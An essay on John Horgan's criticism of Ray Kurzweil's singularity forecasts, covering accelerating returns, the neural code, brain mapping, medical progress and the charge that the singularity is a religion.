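# John Horgan's criticism of Ray Kurzweil and the singularity

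## Kurzweil's forecast and Horgan's view of science before 2008

John Horgan is an American science journalist, best known for his book *The End of Science* (1996). Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who expects computers to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with far more capable machines around 2045, in a transformation he calls the singularity. Since 2008 Horgan has argued that this forecast is a religious vision presented as science, citing how little scientists understand the brain, the slow progress of medicine, and the singularity movement's resemblance to a faith. Kurzweil answers that he is extrapolating from measured trends in technology. Both men had formed their views well before 2008. Kurzweil came to his as an inventor who needed to decide when to launch his products. Horgan had already reported on one wave of AI forecasts and been disappointed by it.

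### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point near which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased. Von Neumann thought that technology was advancing ever faster and seemed to be approaching a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

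Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, joined the two ideas. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arrive through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. He counted human extinction among the possible results and doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined.

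Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life changes irreversibly. In his account, growth stays finite throughout and looks like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. Kurzweil is more optimistic than Vinge, who feared that machines would push people aside. Kurzweil expects people to become partly machine, so that civilization after the singularity is still human. He calls someone a "singularitarian" if they understand the singularity and have thought about what it means for their own life.

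### What Kurzweil predicted

Kurzweil came to forecasting through invention. *What's Your Law?* (2004) identifies him as the principal developer of the first software that could read print in any typeface. In his experience, most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, so in the 1980s he began to model technological trends in order to design for the computers that would exist several years later. He then used the models for forecasts that went well beyond product planning.

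Kurzweil's first forecast is for 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that expert judges who questioned an unseen correspondent on any subject could not tell the computer from a person. He based this forecast on the brain, estimating that reproducing its functions would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan it, learn how each of its several hundred regions operates, and have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

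Kurzweil's forecast leaves a lot of room for error in its hardware estimate. Simulating each connection between neurons in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second (10¹¹ neurons, with 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second and 10³ calculations per signal). On his growth curve, a thousandfold underestimate would delay his date by only about nine years, and a billionfold one by about twenty-four. The objection that the brain is more complicated than Kurzweil thinks therefore barely changes the date. Horgan's later objection, that nobody knows the neural code (the rules by which electrical and chemical activity in the brain becomes perception, memory and thought), is harder to accommodate, because faster computers do not supply the missing rules.

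The second date is 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by then, through merging with the intelligence they have created. It also quotes his claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That standard is more demanding than the Turing test, which a machine passes by conversation alone, and at least as broad as what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

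Kurzweil also makes two predictions about death. He thinks that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. With the physician Terry Grossman he wrote a health guide, *Fantastic Voyage*, which advises readers to use present knowledge to stay well until biotechnology and nanotechnology (the building of devices at the scale of molecules) have matured. He also expects mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist" because he thinks a person's pattern matters, since it persists while the particles in the body change within weeks. He argues that an upload would be good enough if it resembled the original as closely as a person resembles himself or herself a minute later. A copy could pass this test of likeness while the original was still alive, so the test leaves open whether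 uploading saves anyone from dying.

### The law of accelerating returns

The dates depend on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people use the methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner. A technology that becomes more effective also attracts more money, which speeds up its development further. Any method eventually runs out of potential, and then another takes over.

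Kurzweil's main evidence is the history of computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Over that period, engineers had moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He therefore expected the trend to continue after transistors stopped shrinking, which he predicted would happen by 2019.

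An appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* puts the argument into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil supposes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = cW,

where c is a constant, so knowledge grows exponentially. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, and the exponent itself starts to grow exponentially.

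Kurzweil's forecast depends heavily on how computing power translates into knowledge. If doubling the power always doubles the rate of new knowledge, the first result follows. But if discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, the rate might rise only with the square root of W. At constant spending, knowledge would then grow roughly with the square of time, which is respectable but far from explosive. Kurzweil considers his own assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. Horgan more or less believes that the easy discoveries in science have run out.

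Kurzweil's most striking figure is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The sum is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The century comes to

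10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years.

The same counting reproduces another of Kurzweil's claims, that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 calendar years (20 + 40 + 5 × 8 = 100). This method is generous because it applies each decade's closing rate to the whole decade. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10,230 years of progress for the century, and a rate that rises smoothly gives about 14,800. Either correction would leave his argument largely intact, since 10,000 years of progress in a century would still be extraordinary.

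The problem with Kurzweil's calculation is its inputs. It treats progress as one quantity with one rate, which he estimates in the notes behind the figure from the time a new communications technology takes to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. Between the mobile phone and the Web, the adoption time fell by 7.4 percent a year, and from this he gets a rate of progress that doubles about every nine years. Over the 94 years from radio to the Web, however, it fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year. At that pace, the rate of progress doubles about every 43 years, and the century yields roughly 250 years of progress.

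Kurzweil prefers the recent figure because he believes the acceleration is itself accelerating. He may be right, but then the 20,000 years depend heavily on one short interval between two products and on the doubling continuing for another hundred years. It is also unclear why how fast Americans adopt telephones should track how fast biologists learn to stop aging.

Still, this kind of extrapolation has been more accurate than expert intuition before. Kurzweil recalls that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. The Human Genome Project finished two and a half years early. But geneticists could count DNA bases to work out what fraction of the genome remained, and neuroscientists have no such measure of how much of the brain they understand.

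### Horgan and the AI boom of the 1980s

Horgan at first believed optimistic forecasts about AI. In 1984 he was working for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* when it produced a special issue on how AI would transform the world. He recalls in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* that he edited an article by Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist who expected AI to take over the work of doctors, lawyers, financiers and other specialists before long. The excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Hayes-Roth, Wallich and colleagues (1984) wrote in the subtitle of *The machine as partner of the new professional* that expert systems "may soon usurp human roles". Horgan assumed that researchers would one day build an all-purpose intelligence like HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. Hardware and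 software were improving quickly, and he saw no reason to doubt authorities such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Soon afterward the field entered an "AI winter", a period of disillusionment and falling funding. In 1998, while researching his book *The Undiscovered Mind*, Horgan tracked down Hayes-Roth and asked how the predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed and told him, "You've got a mean streak." He conceded that AI had disappointed. He said that human minds deal with dozens of variables at once, and that programmers cannot easily adapt an algorithm for one specialized task, such as chess, to another.

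One failed forecast about expert systems is weak evidence against Kurzweil, who reasons from long trends in hardware and from a plan to copy the brain, but it helps explain why Horgan was slow to trust the next confident date. Vinge also acknowledged in 1993 that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, and he gave his range of dates so that nobody could accuse him of vagueness.

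### *The End of Science*

Horgan was a staff writer at *Scientific American* from 1986 until 1997, when the magazine fired him in a dispute over *The End of Science*, according to Mind-Body Problems' *About John Horgan*. The book annoyed many scientists. In *The Final Frontier*, Horgan recalls attending the Nobel banquet in December 1996, where David Lee, who shared that year's physics prize, deplored the "doomsayers" who thought science was ending.

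The thesis concerns pure science, which seeks understanding for its own sake. Horgan (1997), in *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, argues that the greatest obstacle to pure science is its own success. Researchers already have a map of physical reality from quarks to galaxies and an outline history from the big bang to *Homo sapiens*. Horgan thinks both are essentially true and will last. Future scientists will fill in details and find applications, but he does not expect them to match quantum mechanics or evolution by natural selection. He calls a theory "fundamental" if it applies very broadly in space and time, and he admits that the book should have explained this.

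Many of the answerable questions still open in science concern details, such as when human ancestors began to walk upright, and many of the deep ones may be impossible to answer. Horgan's example is whether the universe or life was inevitable. Scientists cannot work out the probability of either because they have only one universe and one history of life to study.

Ambitious scientists who want to do more than fill in details turn to what Horgan calls ironic science, which is speculation that evidence cannot confirm. Like literature or philosophy, it offers interesting opinions but does not converge on the truth. His main example is superstring theory, which holds that matter, space and time arise from tiny strings in ten or more dimensions. Physicists would need an accelerator 1,000 light years around to probe anything that small directly.

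Some reviewers replied that the end of science is itself an untestable, ironic hypothesis. Horgan answers that any prediction about human culture is an educated guess, and that his is more plausible than the prediction that science will produce revelations forever. That seems fair, but it lowers the standard of proof for all such predictions, including Kurzweil's. Sheffield (2026), in *Science was always threatened by human limits*, asked Horgan whether he would retract the thesis after thirty years, and Horgan said no.

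The book already discussed superintelligent machines. Backreaction's *Book review* (2018) lists machine science among the book's chapters, and Horgan called speculation about the ultimate purposes of such minds "scientific theology". In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* he names the physicist Freeman Dyson as his favorite practitioner. Dyson argued in 1979 that intelligence could survive almost forever in an expanding universe by conserving energy, and later imagined it spreading until the cosmos became one vast mind. Another physicist, Frank Tipler, proposed that a godlike machine at the end of time would resurrect every creature that ever lived. Kurzweil's last stage of history, in which intelligence saturates the matter of the universe and the universe "wakes up", is close to Dyson's picture. Horgan had therefore classed this kind of idea as theology nine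 years before *The Singularity Is Near* appeared.

It is unclear how seriously Horgan meant the chapter as a forecast. In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, Horgan (2026) calls the passage on superintelligent machines "an ironic riff" and says that he otherwise resisted making predictions about applied science in the book. He was less restrained in his 1997 summary, where he calls nanotechnology a "quasi-scientific cult", doubts that fusion power will ever pay, and suggests that immortality may be impossible because aging has no single cause for biologists to remove.

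### Acceleration and limits

Kurzweil treats the modern burst of discovery and invention as the latest stretch of a curve that began with the first living cells. Horgan calls it "an aberration, a fluke", the product of an unusual convergence of social, intellectual and political conditions, and thinks that people expect it to last mainly because they grew up in it. Past progress alone doesn't show which of them is right, since the early part of a curve that will level off looks much like an exponential. Kurzweil grants that each technology levels off but claims that a successor takes over, whereas Horgan claims that this no longer happens in fundamental science.

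Vinge had considered both futures in 1993. He wrote that if machines never became more intelligent than humans, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, bringing a golden age that was also an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. Stent had said that transhuman intelligence would invalidate his forecast. The same exception is relevant to Horgan's argument because he lists human cognition among the limits on science. A much more intelligent machine might remove that limit, though it could still observe only one universe.

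Kurzweil's forecast requires few new laws of nature, but it does require engineers and doctors to do far more with the known ones. Horgan conceded in 1997 that applied science "obviously has much further to go". *The End of Science* therefore could not rule out the singularity by itself, and Horgan needed an argument specifically about brains and bodies.

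## Horgan's case from the brain and medicine, 2008 to 2010

Horgan made that argument in three articles over two years. The longest, *The Consciousness Conundrum* (Horgan, 2008), came out in June 2008 in a special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine where he had worked during the AI boom. He argued that neuroscientists don't know how a brain makes a mind, so it is naive to talk of soon merging minds with computers or moving them into computers. He added the record of medicine in a *Newsweek* essay in May 2009, and wrote about Kurzweil's claims for the genome in a *Scientific American* column in June 2010. He updated the 2008 article in 2016.

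### Ten quadrillion operations a second

Horgan begins with a calculation that he attributes to singularity enthusiasts. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which signal to one another across gaps called synapses. A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. Suppose that the brain has one quadrillion synapses, that each handles ten spikes a second, and that each spike handled counts as one computer operation. The brain then performs

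10¹⁵ × 10 = 10¹⁶

operations a second, or ten quadrillion. In 2008 IBM was selling a supercomputer that could in principle reach three quadrillion, and Horgan agreed that supercomputers would pass ten quadrillion within a decade. In the 2016 update, Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, he noted that some already had.

Horgan doubts that spikes are all that matters. Steven Rose, a British neurobiologist he interviewed, suspects that the brain also computes through genetic and hormonal processes, at scales above and below the single neuron. If so, the true figure could be many orders of magnitude higher. The estimate is also uncertain for spikes alone. In *The Myth of Mind Control*, Horgan (2004) had assumed one spike per synapse per second and got a figure ten times lower.

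Kurzweil uses the same number but reaches it differently. In Kurzweil (2006), *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, he explains that he scaled up from software that reproduces what particular brain regions do, rather than counting spikes. His estimates ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, and he used the highest. A higher estimate would barely change his predicted dates, so Horgan needed an objection that faster hardware would not resolve.

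### Rate, temporal and population codes

That objection concerns the neural code. The British physiologist Edgar Adrian found the first candidate in the 1930s, when he saw that neurons involved in touch fired faster as he pressed harder on them. This is a rate code, in which only the number of spikes in a given time carries information. Horgan compares it to communicating solely by humming at different pitches.

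In a temporal code, the timing of the spikes matters too. Horgan's 2008 example uses two strings, 010101 and 100011, in which 1 stands for a spike and 0 for a silence. Both contain three spikes, so they mean the same thing in a rate code but different things in a temporal code. Six time slots can hold zero to six spikes, so a rate code allows seven possible messages, while a temporal code allows 2⁶ = 64. A scientist who recorded every spike perfectly but assumed a rate code would miss most of those distinctions.

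Horgan reported that some neuroscientists expect temporal codes to predominate in brain areas that handle decisions, where neurons fire only once or twice a second. A blogger objected in Thinking as Hobby's *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008) that scientists already understand spike timing in a simpler case, the barn owl, which locates a sound by comparing when spikes from its two ears arrive. The example shows that researchers can work out a code for one task without a theory of the whole brain.

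Information may also lie in the joint activity of many neurons, which neuroscientists call a population code. Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *The Singularity*, describe two versions. Gerald Edelman thought groups of neurons compete until one group best matches what the animal perceives, while Wolf Singer thought the code involved large numbers of neurons firing in step. Singer also thought the brain probably uses several codes at once. At the other extreme, Christof Koch and Itzhak Fried had recorded a single neuron, in an epilepsy patient, that responded only to three quite different pictures of Bill Clinton.

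The codes may even change. In experiments that Horgan described in 2004, monkeys learned to control a robot arm through electrodes in the motor cortex. When researchers tied down a monkey's real arm, the monkey controlled the robot arm with an entirely different set of signals. Koch told Horgan that there "may be no universal principle" beyond the brain's ability to invent codes as it needs them. If so, neuroscientists can't expect a discovery like that of the genetic code, a single scheme that governs heredity in all organisms. They would have to decipher many local codes, some of them unique to one person.

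Horgan was less pessimistic about understanding the brain than his articles on Kurzweil suggest. In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem*, another essay from the same year, Horgan (2008) called himself "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the neural code within the next few decades. He expected better electrodes and scanners to make this possible, which is close to Kurzweil's reasoning. Kurzweil expected scientists to understand the brain by the mid-2020s, so the two men were perhaps twenty years apart on this point.

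### The cerebroscope

The 2016 version includes a thought experiment from Rose, in which a "cerebroscope" records everything happening in his brain, at every scale, as he watches a red bus come down the street. Rose thinks scientists still could not tell from the recording what he feels, because his response grows out of his whole past, including a childhood incident in which a bus almost ran him over. They would need his whole neural and hormonal history, his experiences, and knowledge of the society around him. Horgan concludes that each psyche is "fundamentally irreducible, unpredictable, inexplicable" and therefore not simple enough to extract and transfer.

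The conclusion about transfer doesn't follow. If the near miss still affects how Rose reacts to buses, it must have left some trace in his brain or body. A complete enough copy would contain that trace even if nobody could interpret it, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read. The cerebroscope works much better as an argument against mind reading. Rose's separate objection to uploading is that human selves evolved in emotional, flesh-and-blood primates and are more than algorithms that can run on any material. If he is right, a copy of the brain's information processing would leave something out, but the red bus example doesn't show this.

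### What depends on the neural code

Some of the technologies in Kurzweil's forecast depend on the neural code more than others. Merging with machines seems to depend on it most, since a chip that gives someone knowledge of French has to write in a form the brain can use. But Horgan had reported a counterexample in 2004, the cochlear implant. When these implants appeared in the 1980s, many neuroscientists expected them to work poorly because they stimulate the auditory nerve so crudely. Yet some deaf recipients can talk on the telephone, because their brains learn to use the strange signals. An interface can therefore work without a full understanding of the code if the brain adapts to it. Hearing is a favorable case, though, and nobody has shown that a brain could adapt to an implanted memory.

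The equipment is also hard to get into the brain. Electrodes require holes in the skull and risk infection and brain damage. Kurzweil expected that by the late 2020s, microscopic robots called nanobots would enter through the capillaries. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that these robots would be seven microns across and that the gaps between brain cells are minuscule. Linden (2011), in *The Singularity is Far*, compares the task to driving a Volkswagen Beetle through a parking lot where the cars stand half an inch apart and vital cables fill the gaps.

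Uploading requires less understanding than Horgan supposes, though still a good deal. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. He was answering Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Allen's colleague Mark Greaves, who had argued that a scan is not enough. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen thought a modeler would also need to know how the scanned parts behave. Allen seems right about this. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how they change with use. Someone who wanted to run the copy would have to know those local rules, even if they didn't understand what the resulting activity meant.

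AI needs the neural code only if engineers have to copy the brain to build it. In 2008 it was reasonable to read Kurzweil as saying they did, because he expected the software for human-level AI to come from reverse engineering the brain. But in his reply to Kelly he had already written that the brain was not the only source of intelligent algorithms, and until recently had not been a major one. He used reverse engineering as "an existence proof", to show that at least one route would be open within a couple of decades. Allen also listed building an equivalent from scratch as a route to human-level AI. He doubted it because AI research was progressing slowly, and ignorance of the brain is not evidence for that claim.

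### How much information the brain's design takes

Kurzweil answers complaints about the brain's complexity by arguing that its design must fit in the genome. In his 2010 Scientific American column, *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan quotes him as writing that the compressed genome is "only about 50 million bytes" and that the brain is therefore at least 100 million times simpler than it appears. Four years earlier, Kurzweil had given a range of 30 to 100 million bytes. Horgan replied that research in genetics and neuroscience had been uncovering ever deeper levels of complexity, which had thwarted medical applications.

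The biologist P. Z. Myers argued that the size of the genome puts no limit on the complexity of what develops from it, because interactions during growth add information. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors on an Intel chip and announces how little information it takes to create all the software that runs on it. Kurzweil had protested that he never proposed to decode the brain from the genome and was rebutting the idea that an artificial brain would need trillions of lines of code. He pointed to repetition in the brain's structure. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times. Myers accepted the repetition but said that each neuron of a given type is still unique in ways that the genome does not specify.

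A rough calculation shows how far apart the two quantities are. To list the brain's wiring, one could record for each synapse which of the 100 billion neurons it leads to. Picking one out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, or 4.6 bytes, so one quadrillion synapses take

10¹⁵ × 4.6 = 4.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

about 90 million times Kurzweil's 50 million. (Patterns in the wiring would shorten the list, and the strengths of the synapses would lengthen it.) This is close to Kurzweil's own factor of 100 million. He treats the factor as a measure of how much simpler the brain is than it looks. It is also a rough measure of how much of the adult brain may come from growth, chance and experience.

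If growth followed fixed rules and took in nothing from outside, a short recipe together with the rules would describe the brain completely, and Kurzweil would have the stronger argument. Even then, using the recipe would require knowing the rules by which proteins and cells interact, which the genome doesn't list. Building a machine that learns may require only something comparable to the recipe and a lot of experience to train it on, but uploading Ray Kurzweil would require the contents of his adult brain, so the 50 million bytes would be of little help.

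### Slow medicine and the exponential reply

Most of Horgan's medical evidence comes from his *Newsweek* essay, *Science Cult* (Horgan, 2009). He reports that hundreds of clinical trials of gene therapy had produced no unqualified success, and that the treatments had sickened some patients and killed others. The United States had spent more than $70 billion on cancer research since 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's annual budget had grown from $250 million to $5 billion. Overall cancer mortality nevertheless rose until the early 1990s and then fell only slightly, largely because fewer men smoked.

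Devices that replace lost functions of the nervous system had a mixed record. More than 100,000 people had cochlear implants, but most of the few blind people who had tried artificial retinas saw only bright spots. Paralyzed patients who used implanted electrodes to move a cursor found the method slow and unreliable. In 2010 Horgan also cited a string of failed Alzheimer's drugs and Nicholas Wade's reporting in *The New York Times* that the genome had so far brought medicine few of its promised benefits.

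Aaron Saenz, a writer for the website Singularity Hub, replied to Horgan that exponential growth is easy to mistake for a lack of progress in its early stages. Thirty doublings turn 1 into about a billion, but after twenty the total is only about a million, a tenth of one percent of the final amount.

Kurzweil had made the same defense to other critics. He told Kelly that the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, attracted little notice when it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, though on a logarithmic chart this looked identical to the later growth from 10 million to 80 million. In the *Newsweek* article *I, Robot*, Lyons (2009) mocked Kurzweil's prediction that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, when the fastest had just passed one quadrillion. Kurzweil answered that IBM was building a machine of that speed for 2012. Twenty is a little over four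 doublings, so if speed doubles every year, a prediction that is twenty times too high is about four years early. Kurzweil was more impatient with Allen, complaining in *Kurzweil Responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written specifically to answer objections such as the brain being too complicated.

These defenses are strong for computer hardware, as they were for the Human Genome Project, because people can agree on what is doubling. Myers's complaint was that Kurzweil offers no such baseline for knowledge of the brain. Without one, Saenz's reply applies equally well to any slow field, including one that will never speed up.

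Saenz's reply becomes testable once its defender names a quantity and a doubling time. Suppose someone had said in 2010 that the number of inherited diseases doctors can cure doubles every two years. By 2026 the number should have grown 256-fold, and if it had grown only tenfold, the claim would be false. The reply would also fail if the tools improved exponentially while the results grew linearly. Linden believes this happens in biology. He accepts that data about the brain grow exponentially but thinks insight grows linearly. His example is an atlas of gene activity in the mouse brain, which researchers find very useful but which has produced few "Eureka!" moments.

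The argument in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) suggests how both trends could hold at once. If each further 1 percent of improvement is ten times harder than the last, and research capacity doubles every year, then capacity takes log₂10, or about 3.3, years to grow tenfold, and the field advances by 1 percent in that time. Exponentially better tools would then produce linear progress. Nobody has shown that brain research gets harder at this rate, and neither Linden nor Kurzweil measures insight. AI Impacts similarly complains that Allen's claims about the pace of brain science are too qualitative to yield a date.

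### Brain maps and medicine since 2010

Brain mapping has advanced a great deal. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) combined the wiring of a cubic millimeter of one mouse's brain with recordings of activity in the same tissue. The data cover about 500 million synapses and the responses of more than 70,000 neurons to videos. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. By Horgan's figure of one quadrillion synapses, a human brain has two million times as many as the mouse sample. That gap is about 21 doublings, which would encourage Kurzweil because he expects technology to improve exponentially.

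Researchers also trained an AI model on the mouse recordings. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that the model can predict how the neurons will respond to kinds of images that were absent from its training. In 2008 Horgan had written that people would embrace a theory of the neural code if it helped to "predict, heal and enhance ourselves", even if consciousness stayed mysterious. The model meets the prediction part of that standard for a small piece of mouse visual cortex, but it is still far from a code for memories or intentions. Uploading also requires more than maps and recordings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says a working model also needs molecular details that determine the strength of synapses and how readily neurons fire.

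Several of Horgan's medical examples are now outdated. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a system using electrodes implanted in the brain of a man with the paralyzing disease ALS had turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97 percent accuracy. The following year they described a version that produced a synthetic voice almost instantly. The software learned which patterns of brain activity accompany which sounds, so it needed only limited, practical knowledge of the neural code.

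Gene therapy now has clear successes. US regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in December 2023, and in May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing therapy they had designed for his mutation. The dangers Horgan described remain, and two teenagers died of liver failure in 2025 after gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. The American Cancer Society calculated in 2025 that the US cancer death rate fell 34 percent between 1991 and 2022. Less smoking explains much of the fall, as Horgan said of the earlier decline, but the society also credits earlier detection and better treatment.

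Life expectancy in the United States has barely risen, from about 78 years in 2008 to about 79 in 2024, after a sharp drop and recovery during the COVID-19 pandemic. That is a gain of less than a month per year. Kurzweil expects people to live as long as they want, which would eventually require medicine to add about a year of remaining life for every year that passes.

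## The charge that the singularity is a religion, and the replies

Horgan argued from the brain and medicine that the singularity won't come soon, and he also offers an explanation for why people believe in it anyway. In the 2016 Scientific American version of his article on the neural code, he calls the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and traces its appeal to a yearning for transcendence. Across his articles, the charge combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false: that the forecast has the content of a religion, that people believe it because they want to escape death, that believers behave like a cult, and that they neglect real problems.

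### "The rapture for nerds"

Many evangelical Christians expect the rapture, in which Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Horgan credits the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod with calling the singularity "the rapture for nerds". *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), a review of MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, quotes the phrase. MacLeod may not have invented it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion, the novelist Charlie Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere. The joke was about ten years old by June 2008, when *Waiting for the Rapture* (Zorpette, 2008) used a variant of it to introduce the magazine issue that carried Horgan's first article on the singularity.

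### The Singularity Summit of October 2008

Horgan put the charge to Kurzweil in person that October in San Jose, at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for people interested in the singularity. *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008) is a sympathetic attendee's account. Horgan argued that progress had been flat in nuclear fusion, infectious disease, cancer, gene therapy and mental illness. He then criticized the movement for "rhetoric that is more appropriate to religion than science", which he thought could damage the standing of science when it badly needed public support.

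Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially. He claimed exponential growth only for fields that become information sciences, and said medicine was becoming one. The restriction is sensible, but he needs to say in advance which fields qualify. Otherwise he can explain any field that stalls by saying it hasn't become an information science yet.

In another part of the exchange, reported in *Will machines outsmart man?* (Grossman, 2008), Horgan asked whether the neural code behind human reasoning would run on a different substrate. Kurzweil replied that a machine with emotional intelligence that passed the Turing test would convince people it was conscious, but "that's not a philosophical demonstration". This is a more modest claim than a preacher would probably have made. But it does not settle whether an uploaded copy would be conscious, which anyone considering uploading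 would want to know, beyond whether the copy convinces other people.

### Immortality, resurrection and a date

Kurzweil's beliefs resemble religious ones in content. He expects people to escape death, hopes to bring back his dead father, and says roughly when all this will become possible. In *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, the philosopher Messerly (2016) replies that Horgan confuses religious immortality with technological immortality. Messerly thinks that people believe in the religious kind only because they yearn for it, and that the evidence is against it, since the dead don't talk to us. He argues that the technological kind rests on scientific possibilities. Horgan himself wrote that cracking the neural code could in principle make uploading a reality. Messerly concludes that the singularity is science fiction for now, but not pseudoscience.

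Messerly's argument seems right, but it shows only that what Kurzweil forecasts is possible in principle. That is a low standard, which interstellar travel also meets. Kurzweil's forecast includes a timetable, which the argument doesn't support.

Religious-studies scholars have examined the resemblance more closely than either man. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In those texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world until God defeats evil and sets up a new kingdom, where the faithful live forever in glorified bodies. The course of events is fixed in advance. In Kurzweil's and Moravec's books, the problem is the body, which makes people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Evolution guarantees the outcome instead of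 God, cyberspace is the new kingdom, and the dead return as simulations. In the Guardian essay *God in the Machine*, a former Bible-school student adds that Kurzweil's epochs of evolution resemble the stages into which theologians at the school divided history.

Geraci thinks Western technologists inherited this pattern from their culture, and he offers Japan as a comparison. Shinto priests there performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. If the engineering alone had suggested uploading and a machine paradise, these ideas should have been just as prominent in Japan. One country is weak evidence, and Geraci admits that nobody knows how religion affects robotics in India, for example. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that religion influences which technological futures people find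 attractive. Geraci says such promises deserve attention "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and funding, and he doesn't use the comparison to judge the forecasts.

Whether the resemblance makes the movement a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism, the broader movement to overcome human limits with technology, easily fits, but the definition is so broad that it arguably also covers a seminar on animal rights.

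Kurzweil had addressed the comparison in *The Singularity Is Near*. He acknowledges similarities but says he came to his views by trying to time his inventions, not by looking for a substitute faith. In a conversation in the book, Bill Gates tells him that his optimism is almost a religious faith. Kurzweil answers that people need a new religion, since a main task of the old ones was to make sense of death when nobody could do much about it. He doesn't want it to have a charismatic leader. When Gates asks whether it has a God, Kurzweil says not yet, but it will. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, recalls an almost identical line from the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine. Horgan was therefore pointing out a resemblance that Kurzweil had openly discussed, and Geraci credits Kurzweil and Moravec with intellectual honesty on this point.

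### The wish to escape death

At 62, with a trick knee and a "trickier memory", Horgan wrote that part of him also "wants very much to believe" in the singularity. Messerly answers the charge of wishful thinking with "I can want things to be true that turn out to be true." Horgan could accept this, because he had already argued on other grounds that the forecast was wrong and brought in the yearning to explain why intelligent people made it.

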